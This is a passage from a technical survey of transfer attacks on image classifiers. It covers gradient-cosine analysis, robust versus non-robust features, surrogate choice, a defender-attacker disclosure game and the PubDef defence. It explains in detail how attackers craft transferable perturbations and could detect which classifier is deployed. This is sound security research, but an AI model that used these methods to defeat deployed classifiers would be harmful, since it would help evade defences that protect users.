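δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂

Substituting it into the first formula gives

ΔL ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(ĝ, g)

In a white-box attack, ĝ and g are the same, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that a transfer attack achieves.

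In the invented example below, ε = 1.

| Target | Length of target's gradient | Surrogate | Cosine | Rise in target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2 | Undefended | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Robust | 0.5 | Undefended | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Robust | 0.5 | Robust | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Robust | 0.5 | The target itself (white-box) | 1 | 0.5 |

Attacks from the undefended surrogate raise the undefended target's loss 24 times as much as the robust target's. A factor of 4 comes from the robust target's shorter gradient, and a factor of 6 comes from the smaller cosine between its gradient and the surrogate's. The shorter gradient weakens every attack, including white-box attacks, while the small cosine protects the target only against attacks from that surrogate. An attacker who uses a robust surrogate recovers most of the effect lost to the small cosine.

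Even a perturbation with a cosine of 0.05 should have more effect than random noise, because the cosine of two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically differs from 0 by only about 0.02.

Adversarial training shortens the gradient almost by design. Under the same approximation, the worst-case loss that the defender minimizes is

L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)‖

so the defender can reduce it by shrinking the gradient. (The norm is the ordinary length for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of the absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget.) This holds only if the attack used in training comes close to the worst case. In Kurakin and colleagues' network, trained on one-step examples, the gradients grew.

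In this formula, only the cosine depends on both the surrogate and the target, so any explanation of why robust surrogates work better on robust targets has to involve it. The length of the target's gradient can't explain the difference, because it is the same whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

The cosine between the two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. A robust surrogate should therefore be as badly aligned with an undefended target as an undefended surrogate is with a robust target, but it should do more damage because the undefended target has the larger gradient. In the example, an attack with a cosine of 0.05 would raise the undefended target's loss by 0.1, compared with 0.025 for the robust target. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, VNI-FGSM likewise does far more damage from a robust surrogate to undefended targets than in the opposite direction.

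Most image experiments use an ℓ∞ budget, which changes the formula slightly. The best perturbation is then an FGSM step computed on the surrogate. The fraction of the white-box increase it achieves is the share of g's total absolute value in entries where the two gradients have the same sign, minus the share in entries where their signs differ. If the matching entries make up 70% of the total, the attack achieves 70% − 30% = 40% of the white-box increase.

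### Tests of the formula and where it fails

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* tested the idea on handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST. The researchers trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits, using several simple kinds of classifier and small neural networks with two hidden layers. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, the ratio of a target's error under transfer to its error under a white-box attack was significantly correlated with the cosine between the target's and surrogate's gradients. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) reports a similar result for deep networks, using derivatives of the model's outputs instead of derivatives of the loss. The sizes of these derivatives and the cosine between them reliably predicted transfer between pairs of models.

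Gradient length tracked vulnerability within one type of classifier, but not across types. Within a type, stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps the model simple) gave shorter gradients and lower error under attack. But the logistic classifier with the longest gradients wasn't the most vulnerable model overall. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* tested no adversarially trained models, so its experiments support the formula but don't show that the cosine is small enough for the formula to explain the results for robust targets.

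The formula also uses only the gradients at the clean image, so it should be accurate for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the loss is nearly linear. By the last step of PGD, the surrogate's and the target's losses may have curved in quite different ways, which makes the formula less reliable at 16/255 than at 4/255.

The formula fails when the target model masks its gradients. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the formula implies that a transfer attack never beats a white-box attack. But transferred one-step examples beat white-box ones on Kurakin and colleagues' network, because the network's own gradients were misleading. A low cosine between the gradients of F and F′ could mean that F′ has masked gradients, so a defender shouldn't treat it as evidence of robustness without also running strong white-box attacks.

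The formula also predicts loss, while the experiments count errors. An image close to the decision boundary may change its label after a rise in loss of 0.025, while one far from it may keep its label after a rise of 0.5. So the cosine isn't necessarily 0.03 for an attack that does 3% of the white-box damage, like the one from Mądry and colleagues' undefended copy.

### Features that adversarial training suppresses

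Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that undefended networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse. This may explain why their gradients differ so much from those of robust networks.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it looks. They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

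E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average when an attacker changes each picture to make the agreement as low as possible:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0, with δ inside the budget

A useful but non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on clean inputs, but a small adversarial perturbation can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training uses any useful feature to lower the loss, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust features, because the attack in its inner loop changes them to indicate a wrong label.

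A hypothetical example with two features connects this to the cosine. Each feature has an average agreement of 0.5 with the label. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, an attacker can lower the first feature's agreement by 0.2 or the second's by 0.8, and these two attacks move the image in perpendicular directions. The first feature is robust because its agreement stays at 0.3 or above, while the second is not robust because its agreement can fall to −0.3.

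An undefended classifier that adds the two features together has gradient components of 0.2 and 0.8, so an attack on it mostly changes the non-robust feature. A robust classifier that uses only the first feature has components of 0.2 and 0. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.24, so a perturbation computed on the undefended classifier lowers the robust classifier's score by about 0.05, compared with 0.2 for a white-box attack of the same size.

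Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are really useful by training a network on almost nothing else:

1. They took a training picture and chose a wrong class t.
2. They changed the picture slightly, until an undefended network classified it as t.
3. They labelled the changed picture as t, so that to a person the label looked wrong.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

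When Ilyas and colleagues chose the label t at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations might also have added a little robust information about t, so the researchers ran a stricter version in which t depended on the true class. Every dog might get the label "cat", for example. The visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong label, but the network still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly.

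"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that started from unrelated pictures and changed each one until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a chosen training picture. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good robust accuracy, even though the new network never saw an adversarial example. Pictures made with an undefended network instead produced a network that was accurate on clean pictures but had almost no robustness. This is good evidence that adversarial training changes which features a network uses.

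*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* tested transfer by training five architectures on images that had been perturbed to make a ResNet-50 predict a wrong class, then relabelled with that class. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that examples transfer when both models use the same non-robust features, but the evidence is limited because the test covered only five architectures and none of the targets was adversarially trained.

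Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't exploit useful features. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer, and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them. Robust and non-robust features may also be less separate than in the two-feature example. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they are entangled, and that non-robust features may be easier for people to interpret than adversarial perturbations suggest.

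### Slightly robust surrogates

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found on ImageNet that a small amount of adversarial training makes a surrogate better at attacking undefended targets. This suggests that adversarial training does more than remove features, since removing features alone should only make the surrogate worse at such attacks. They adversarially trained a series of ResNet-50 networks under ℓ2 budgets between 0 and 5, then used each network to compute targeted adversarial examples from 1,000 images. The attack ran for 300 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows how often undefended targets gave the attacker's chosen label.

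| Undefended target | Surrogate trained at 0 | Surrogate trained at 0.1 | Surrogate trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one level. Attack success against convolutional networks peaked at about this budget and then fell as the budget grew, while success against transformers peaked at a larger budget.

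To find out why, Springer and colleagues measured how well features transfer. They changed one picture until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a second picture, then compared the target's responses to the two pictures in the corresponding layer. With an undefended surrogate, the average cosine similarity between VGG16's two responses was 0.333. It rose to 0.528 for the surrogate trained at 0.1 and fell back to 0.333 for the one trained at 5. Ten of the other eleven targets showed a similar rise and fall, and CLIP's similarity also fell at the end, but only slightly.

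Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network relies on features that all undefended networks largely share, while an undefended network has less in common with the others. As the surrogate becomes more robust, it starts to ignore non-robust features that undefended targets still use. This would explain why transfer to undefended targets first rises and then falls as the surrogate's robustness increases.

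Springer and colleagues got different results when they attacked networks adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Examples from the undefended surrogate didn't transfer to these networks, and success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. The attack was well beyond the targets' training budget, since changing every value by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 24. They measured feature similarity only for undefended targets, so the evidence that robust networks share features with each other is indirect.

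These results also help explain why *Defense That Attacks* found that robust surrogates did more damage to undefended targets, while two other large studies found that they did less. It trained its surrogates at 2/255 under ℓ∞. Every perturbation within that budget has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 3, so the training was no stricter than Springer and colleagues' at about 3, and may well have been milder in effect. The other two studies used more robust surrogates. The comparison is rough because the norms and attacks differ, but it makes mild training a more convincing explanation for the disagreement.

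### Undertrained surrogates and smoother losses

Stopping a surrogate's training early can also improve transfer. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and saved a copy after each one. They attacked other networks with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. MI-FGSM reduced a GoogLeNet's accuracy to 26.64% when the surrogate was a fully trained ResNet-18, and to 5.62% when it was an earlier copy of the same network. The ResNet-18 copies that transferred best came from roughly the 20th to the 40th epoch.

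At each stage of the surrogate's training, Miller and Vosoughi measured the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients at the clean picture. It rose sharply after the 30th pass, when they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, and transfer improved at the same point. But in many cases the cosine then stayed about as high while transfer got worse, so it explains only part of the change in transfer.

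The other part seems to be curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. For four of the five surrogate architectures, curvature reached a low point at the training stage that transferred best, then rose. The exception, MobileNetV2, also gained the least from early stopping. When curvature is high, an iterative attack can get stuck at a small peak in the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't have. Momentum helps attacks escape such peaks, and Miller and Vosoughi found that its advantage correlated with curvature (0.86 on average).

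A linear model combining the cosine and curvature explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy. The two measures probably explain less than this on their own, because the linear model also included a separate constant for each surrogate architecture. The very small p-values also call for caution, since successive copies of one network are not independent observations.

The benefit of early stopping disappeared when both the surrogate and the target were robust. Miller and Vosoughi don't establish why. Adversarial training may have already made the surrogate's loss smooth, leaving little for early stopping to improve. They didn't test undertrained, undefended surrogates on robust targets, which is the case that matters most for an attacker who has F. That attacker would also need a checkpoint from early in F's training, and companies usually publish only the final weights.

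At the standard budgets, robust surrogates do better than undefended ones against robust targets and worse against undefended targets. The surrogate's smoothness alone can't explain this reversal, because it should help against every target. Only a property of the surrogate-target pair, such as the cosine between the two models' gradients or the features they share, can explain it.

### What attribution maps add

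*Defense That Attacks* illustrates the feature explanation using integrated gradients, which also guide the MIG attack, to show which pixels contributed most to a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the map for an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 highlights the head, body and legs, while the map for the undefended version highlights feather texture and patches of background. The researchers suggest that robust networks share these more meaningful features, so a perturbation that disrupts them in one robust network also disrupts them in others.

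The maps illustrate this idea but hardly test it. They cover only a few selected pictures, and the study doesn't measure how similar two maps are or whether that similarity predicts transfer. Their bright areas also don't show where the attack changes the image most, because MIG uses only the sign of each entry and can change a faint background pixel as much as a bright one on the ostrich's head. A better test would calculate the similarity of the maps for all 32 pairs of robust models and check whether it predicts the target's error.

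### Weak targets and large budgets

Djilani and colleagues object that most explanations of transfer were developed using simple attacks, large perturbation budgets and weak targets. They list the main test of gradient similarity as an MNIST experiment with no defended target. Five theories were tested on defended targets, but three of those tests used networks trained on FGSM examples. They say they don't mean to reject all these theories, many of which were tested with the best methods of their time.

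The objection is fair, but it affects the explanations differently. The gradient formula should work better at a budget of 4/255 than at 16/255, because the linear approximation is more accurate for small changes. However, none of the studies above reports the evidence it still needs, the cosine between the gradients of an undefended network and those of one trained against multi-step attacks. The feature explanation rests mainly on experiments that changed the training data, so it depends less on the strength of any one transfer attack. The budget matters more for slightly robust surrogates, because all of Springer and colleagues' main results use 16/255, and these surrogates' advantage over undefended ones might shrink or disappear at 4/255.

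### What fine-tuning should do to the angle

When F′ is made by adversarially fine-tuning F, the two models are identical before the first update, so their input gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 and an attack computed on F is a white-box attack on F′. The first training batch therefore contains the same kind of perturbations that a zero-knowledge adversary would compute on F, and fine-tuning starts by lowering the loss in the directions this attacker uses. A network adversarially trained from random weights never trains on examples computed on F, although it does learn to resist other perturbations within the same budget.

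As F′ changes, later batches contain perturbations computed on its new weights, so the training no longer targets F's gradient directly. F′ may also keep many of F's features, especially if the company fine-tunes briefly or at a low learning rate. The cosine between the two models' gradients will probably fall quickly from 1 but end somewhat higher than it would for a separately trained robust network. Even then, F′ could resist the attack well if its gradient is small.

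The closest available evidence comes from the CLIP experiments in *VEAttack*, where the fine-tuned encoders resisted adversarial examples computed on the original encoder. Even FARE resisted them, although it stays close to the original on clean images. Two models can give the same output for an image and still respond very differently to small changes in it, so similar behaviour on clean images doesn't imply similar gradients.

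None of these studies reports the cosine between the gradients of an original model and those of a version fine-tuned from it. A company that has both models could measure it with two gradient computations per picture, without running an attack. It should repeat the measurement at several stages of fine-tuning and on slightly perturbed pictures, where masked gradients may be easier to notice. It would also need a robust network trained from random weights for comparison. If F's gradients were much better aligned with the fine-tuned network's than with the separately trained network's, the low success rates for separately trained targets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could understate the risk of publishing F.

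## Whether hiding the defence protects the classifier

A company that replaces F with F′ can keep the change secret. Fenaux and colleagues argue that this helps, because attackers do more damage when their surrogate has had the same kind of training as the target. But based on their own figures, secrecy seems to protect F′ well only against an attacker who never suspects a defence, and to make almost no difference against one who considers the possibility.

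### The disclosure game

In Fenaux and colleagues' game, the defender chooses between a defended and an undefended classifier, and the attacker between a defended and an undefended surrogate. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error under attack, averaged over all targets of the type the defender chose. In the secret version, neither player sees the other's choice. In the open version, the defender announces a choice and the attacker then picks a surrogate.

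For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target's error is:

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the open version, the defender announces a defended classifier because doing so gives an error of 36.41%, compared with 58.16% for announcing an undefended one.

In the secret version, the defender can do slightly better. If the attacker always uses a defended surrogate, an undefended target has the lower error (34.84%). But if the defender always deployed an undefended target, the attacker would switch surrogates and get 58.16%. The defender's best option is to choose at random. Let q be the probability of deploying the undefended classifier. The expected error is then:

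- with an undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q
- with a defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

The first expression rises with q and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at q = 6.40 / 29.72, or 21.53%. Both then equal 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker's best strategy is to use an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the defender announces a fixed choice instead, the error is 36.41%, which is 0.34 points higher.

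### What an announcement costs

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this calculation for nine attacks on two datasets. Announcing a fixed choice left the defender between 0.02 and 1.04 points worse off in 11 of the 18 cases. In the other seven, including VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the defender's best strategy is the same fixed choice in both versions, so hiding it has no benefit.

A real attacker would also choose which attack to use. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, the protection from hiding the defence fell to 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or 9 images in 5,000, and to zero on CIFAR-10.

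Keeping an attacker unaware that the target might be defended protects it much more. Such a zero-knowledge adversary always uses an undefended surrogate. With VNI-FGSM, this lowers a defended target's error by 6.40 points on ImageNet and 13.79 on CIFAR-10, compared with an attack from a defended surrogate. The attacker in the game knows that the target may be defended, and on ImageNet uses a defended surrogate about 95% of the time. Adversarial training is well known and robust models are free to download, so a company can't rely on attackers overlooking it.

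### Where the 0.34 points come from

The gain from secrecy in the ImageNet example comes from clean accuracy. The undefended models misclassify 24.22% of clean pictures and the defended ones 28.34%, so deploying an undefended model 21.53% of the time lowers the average clean error by 0.89 points. But it also raises the average excess error caused by the attack by 0.55 points, from 8.07 to 8.62, which leaves a net gain of 0.34 points.

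If the payoff is excess error instead of total error, announcing the defence no longer hurts the defender against VNI-FGSM. The harm is 0.27 points for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and at most about 0.04 in the other 17 cases. Most of the harm Fenaux and colleagues measured is therefore the extra error that adversarial training causes on clean images.

The payoff also assumes that the attacker alters every picture. If attackers alter fewer than about one picture in eight, the company does best on the ImageNet figures by always deploying the undefended classifier, whether or not it announces this. That calculation assumes a successful attack is no worse than an ordinary mistake, which few companies worried about attackers would accept.

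### Publishing the odds and revealing the draw

The open version of the game allows the defender to announce only a fixed choice. A company could instead announce that it deploys the undefended classifier with a probability of 21.53%. This would not help the attacker, who gets 36.07% with either surrogate at that probability. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that in any zero-sum game with a finite number of choices, the defender can publish its best set of probabilities without helping the attacker.

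The company does have to hide which classifier it has drawn. An attacker who knew this would match the attack to it each time, raising the average error to 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09%. That is 5 points higher than with a secret draw, and also higher than if the company always deployed a defended classifier. A company that isn't sure it can hide the draw should therefore not randomize.

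Hiding the draw may be difficult. If the company draws once and keeps that classifier for months, an attacker can send it adversarial examples from an undefended surrogate. These raise an undefended target's error by 34 points and a defended target's by less than 2, so the attacker could tell which it is from a modest number of answers. If the company draws again for every picture, the attacker can send the same picture ten times and have a 91% chance of reaching the undefended classifier at least once.

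### Attackers the game leaves out

Fenaux and colleagues exclude white-box and query attacks because companies can keep their weights private and limit the number of queries. Excluding these attacks makes deploying an undefended classifier look safer than it is. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran Square Attack with 1,000 queries per picture on ImageNet classifiers. An undefended classifier kept 17.9% accuracy and an adversarially trained one 57.6%. At those accuracies, deploying the undefended classifier 21.53% of the time would lower accuracy by about 8.5 points against such an attacker. If even one attacker in 25 could send that many queries, the expected loss would cancel the 0.34-point gain. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different classifiers.

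Attacks that start from a surrogate and use queries to refine the result may be less of a concern. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) found that this refinement brought little or no benefit on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in tests that included robust targets. The finding doesn't cover Square Attack, which needs no surrogate.

### Weights as a secret key

Security engineers generally hold that a system should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Under the strict version, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A company following this principle could treat the weights of F′ as its key, but should assume that attackers know F′ exists and how the company trained it. Fenaux and colleagues accept that obscurity shouldn't be the only protection, but argue that it often helps.

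Weights work poorly as a secret key, however, because a surrogate that only resembles F′ can often do a third to a half of the white-box damage, whereas a guess that gets most of a cryptographic key right is normally useless. In their survey of attacks, Fenaux and Kerschbaum likewise conclude that attackers who know the training data or the training process can nearly make up for not having the model. Leaked weights are also harder to replace than a leaked key. The company has to train a new classifier, and if it uses the same method, the leaked classifier will be a good surrogate for the new one.

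A company could also hide which of several hardened classifiers it is using. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing different kinds of defence may help more than mixing defended and undefended models. Wang and colleagues warn that this fails if the defences share weaknesses, because one adversarial example may then fool them all. Wang and colleagues didn't test a randomized defence, but they ran PGD attacks at 4/255 between four public, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the attacks' success rates, excluding clean errors.

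| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

Suppose a company uses one of these public models. If it announces that it uses the ConvNeXt-B, the attacker succeeds on 14.2% of pictures. If it picks a model at random, choosing the ConvNeXt-B 45% of the time, the ResNet-50 23%, and the other two 16% each, an attacker using any single surrogate succeeds on at most about 10%. That is a bigger gain than in Fenaux and colleagues' game, although an attacker could reduce it by looking for one perturbation that fools all four models.

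Keeping the weights private looks even more effective. Attacks from the other three models succeed on the ConvNeXt-B at most 2.2% of the time. A company with its own private ConvNeXt-B would probably face a somewhat higher rate, because attackers could use the public ConvNeXt-B as a surrogate.

Wang and colleagues' warning is more convincing for purification, in which the defender tries to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. They computed adversarial examples through one purifier and tested them on eight others, all placed in front of the same undefended classifier. The examples succeeded 58.0% to 96.2% of the time, so switching between these purifiers would give little protection.

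### PubDef: training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to resist transfer attacks from public models, and rely on other safeguards to stop white-box and query attacks. Their attacker can download any public model for the task and use any known transfer attack, but doesn't have the target's weights or training data and can't train or fine-tune a model or run a query attack. They assume the attacker knows the defender's strategy, and they report accuracy under the most successful combination of surrogate and attack. PubDef therefore doesn't depend on hiding that the classifier is defended.

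The defender first computes PGD examples on a few public models, called source models, and then trains a single classifier on clean and adversarial pictures:

min_θ E[ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

Here xᵢ is the adversarial version of image x computed on source model i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that source. Unlike the examples in ordinary adversarial training, these don't depend on θ, so the defender can compute them once, before training. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that this roughly halves the training time for 50 passes through the data. The method resembles ensemble adversarial training, but it uses multi-step attacks, includes robust source models, and leaves out examples computed on the network being trained.

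Sitawarin and colleagues also considered choosing a classifier at random. They trained four classifiers, each against PGD examples from a different source model, and calculated the best probabilities for choosing among them. The expected accuracy was 73.0%. A single classifier trained on all four sources with equal weights scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against each source. It was more accurate than the random choice, and using it doesn't require the defender to keep secret which classifier was chosen.

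To choose the source models, they sorted public models into four groups by training: normal, adversarial under ℓ∞, adversarial under ℓ2, and training for robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. They started with an arbitrary normal model and the most robust model from each other group. They then attacked the trained classifier from every public model, and replaced a group's source if another model in that group produced a more damaging attack. This gave four sources for CIFAR-10, but only three each for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, because public ℓ2 models were hard to find.

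For each dataset, PubDef was tested against 24 public models and 11 attacks, or 264 combinations. The baseline is the most robust adversarially trained model on RobustBench with the same architecture as PubDef.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
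| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef loses little clean accuracy, and on ImageNet it is as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained model is on clean images. Its 63.0% accuracy under attack is the best result from six ways of weighting the sources, and the worst was 57.3%.

The comparison on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet is probably unfair to adversarial training. The baselines for those two datasets are also listed as surrogates, so unless Sitawarin and colleagues excluded them, the strongest attack on each baseline was a white-box attack. This seems to be what happened, because the ImageNet baseline's 36.2% accuracy is close to the 35% or so that a robust ResNet-50 kept under white-box AutoAttack in Djilani and colleagues' tests. In Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet tests, VNI-FGSM from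 a robust surrogate lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average. If the baseline had lost only that much, it would have kept about 55%, and PubDef's lead would be about 8 points instead of 27.

On CIFAR-10, the baseline isn't among the surrogates, so PubDef's lead of almost 20 points is better evidence. But adversarially trained models have improved since 2023. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 count is about 75% accurate under white-box AutoAttack, so its accuracy under these transfer attacks could be higher or lower than PubDef's 88.6%.

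### Surrogates and attacks that PubDef didn't train on

PubDef remains accurate against new surrogates if it has trained on a source from the same group. On CIFAR-10, its lowest accuracy was 90.3% on the four combinations used in training and 88.6% on the other 260. On ImageNet, these figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferred examples occupy only a small part of the space within the perturbation budget, so training on a few of them covers most of the rest. However, the other surrogates weren't completely unforeseen, since the selection procedure checks every public model.

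Leaving out a whole group does much more harm. The table shows PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack after training without one of its four sources.

| Source left out | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Normal | 83.4% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 80.6% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 60.1% |
| Corruption training | 56.9% |

Without either of the last two groups, PubDef does worse than the adversarially trained baseline (68.8%). A company using PubDef would therefore have to watch for new kinds of public model and might have to retrain when one appeared. Adding more sources from the existing groups raised accuracy under attack by only about 1 point.

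Attacking several public models at once didn't help the attacker in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests. The best attack on combinations of four models left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91.7%, higher than the best single-model attack did. They left more sophisticated multi-model attacks to future work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, have since developed one that picks 4 of 20 undefended networks at random for each step. At 16/255, this raised MI-FGSM's success rate against an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 78.3% with four fixed networks to 93.6%. They tested it on four defended models, but not on PubDef. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) evaluates 23 attacks against 11 defences, including a recent defence designed to resist transfer.

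With white-box access, PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. PubDef is also weak against query attacks. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Sitawarin and colleagues added random noise to each input, an existing defence against query attacks. With the stronger of two noise levels, accuracy under attack rose to 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for the adversarially trained model. The noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, only 3.9 points above that of the adversarially trained model with the same noise.

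PubDef's evaluation doesn't fully test disclosure either, because its attacker knows the method but can't train a model. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defence. The obvious surrogate would be a copy of PubDef, trained on perturbations from the same public source models. PubDef's 0% white-box accuracy means that nearly every picture has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, and the copy may well have many of the same adversarial examples. A researcher could test this by training two copies from different random weights and attacking one with examples computed on the other.
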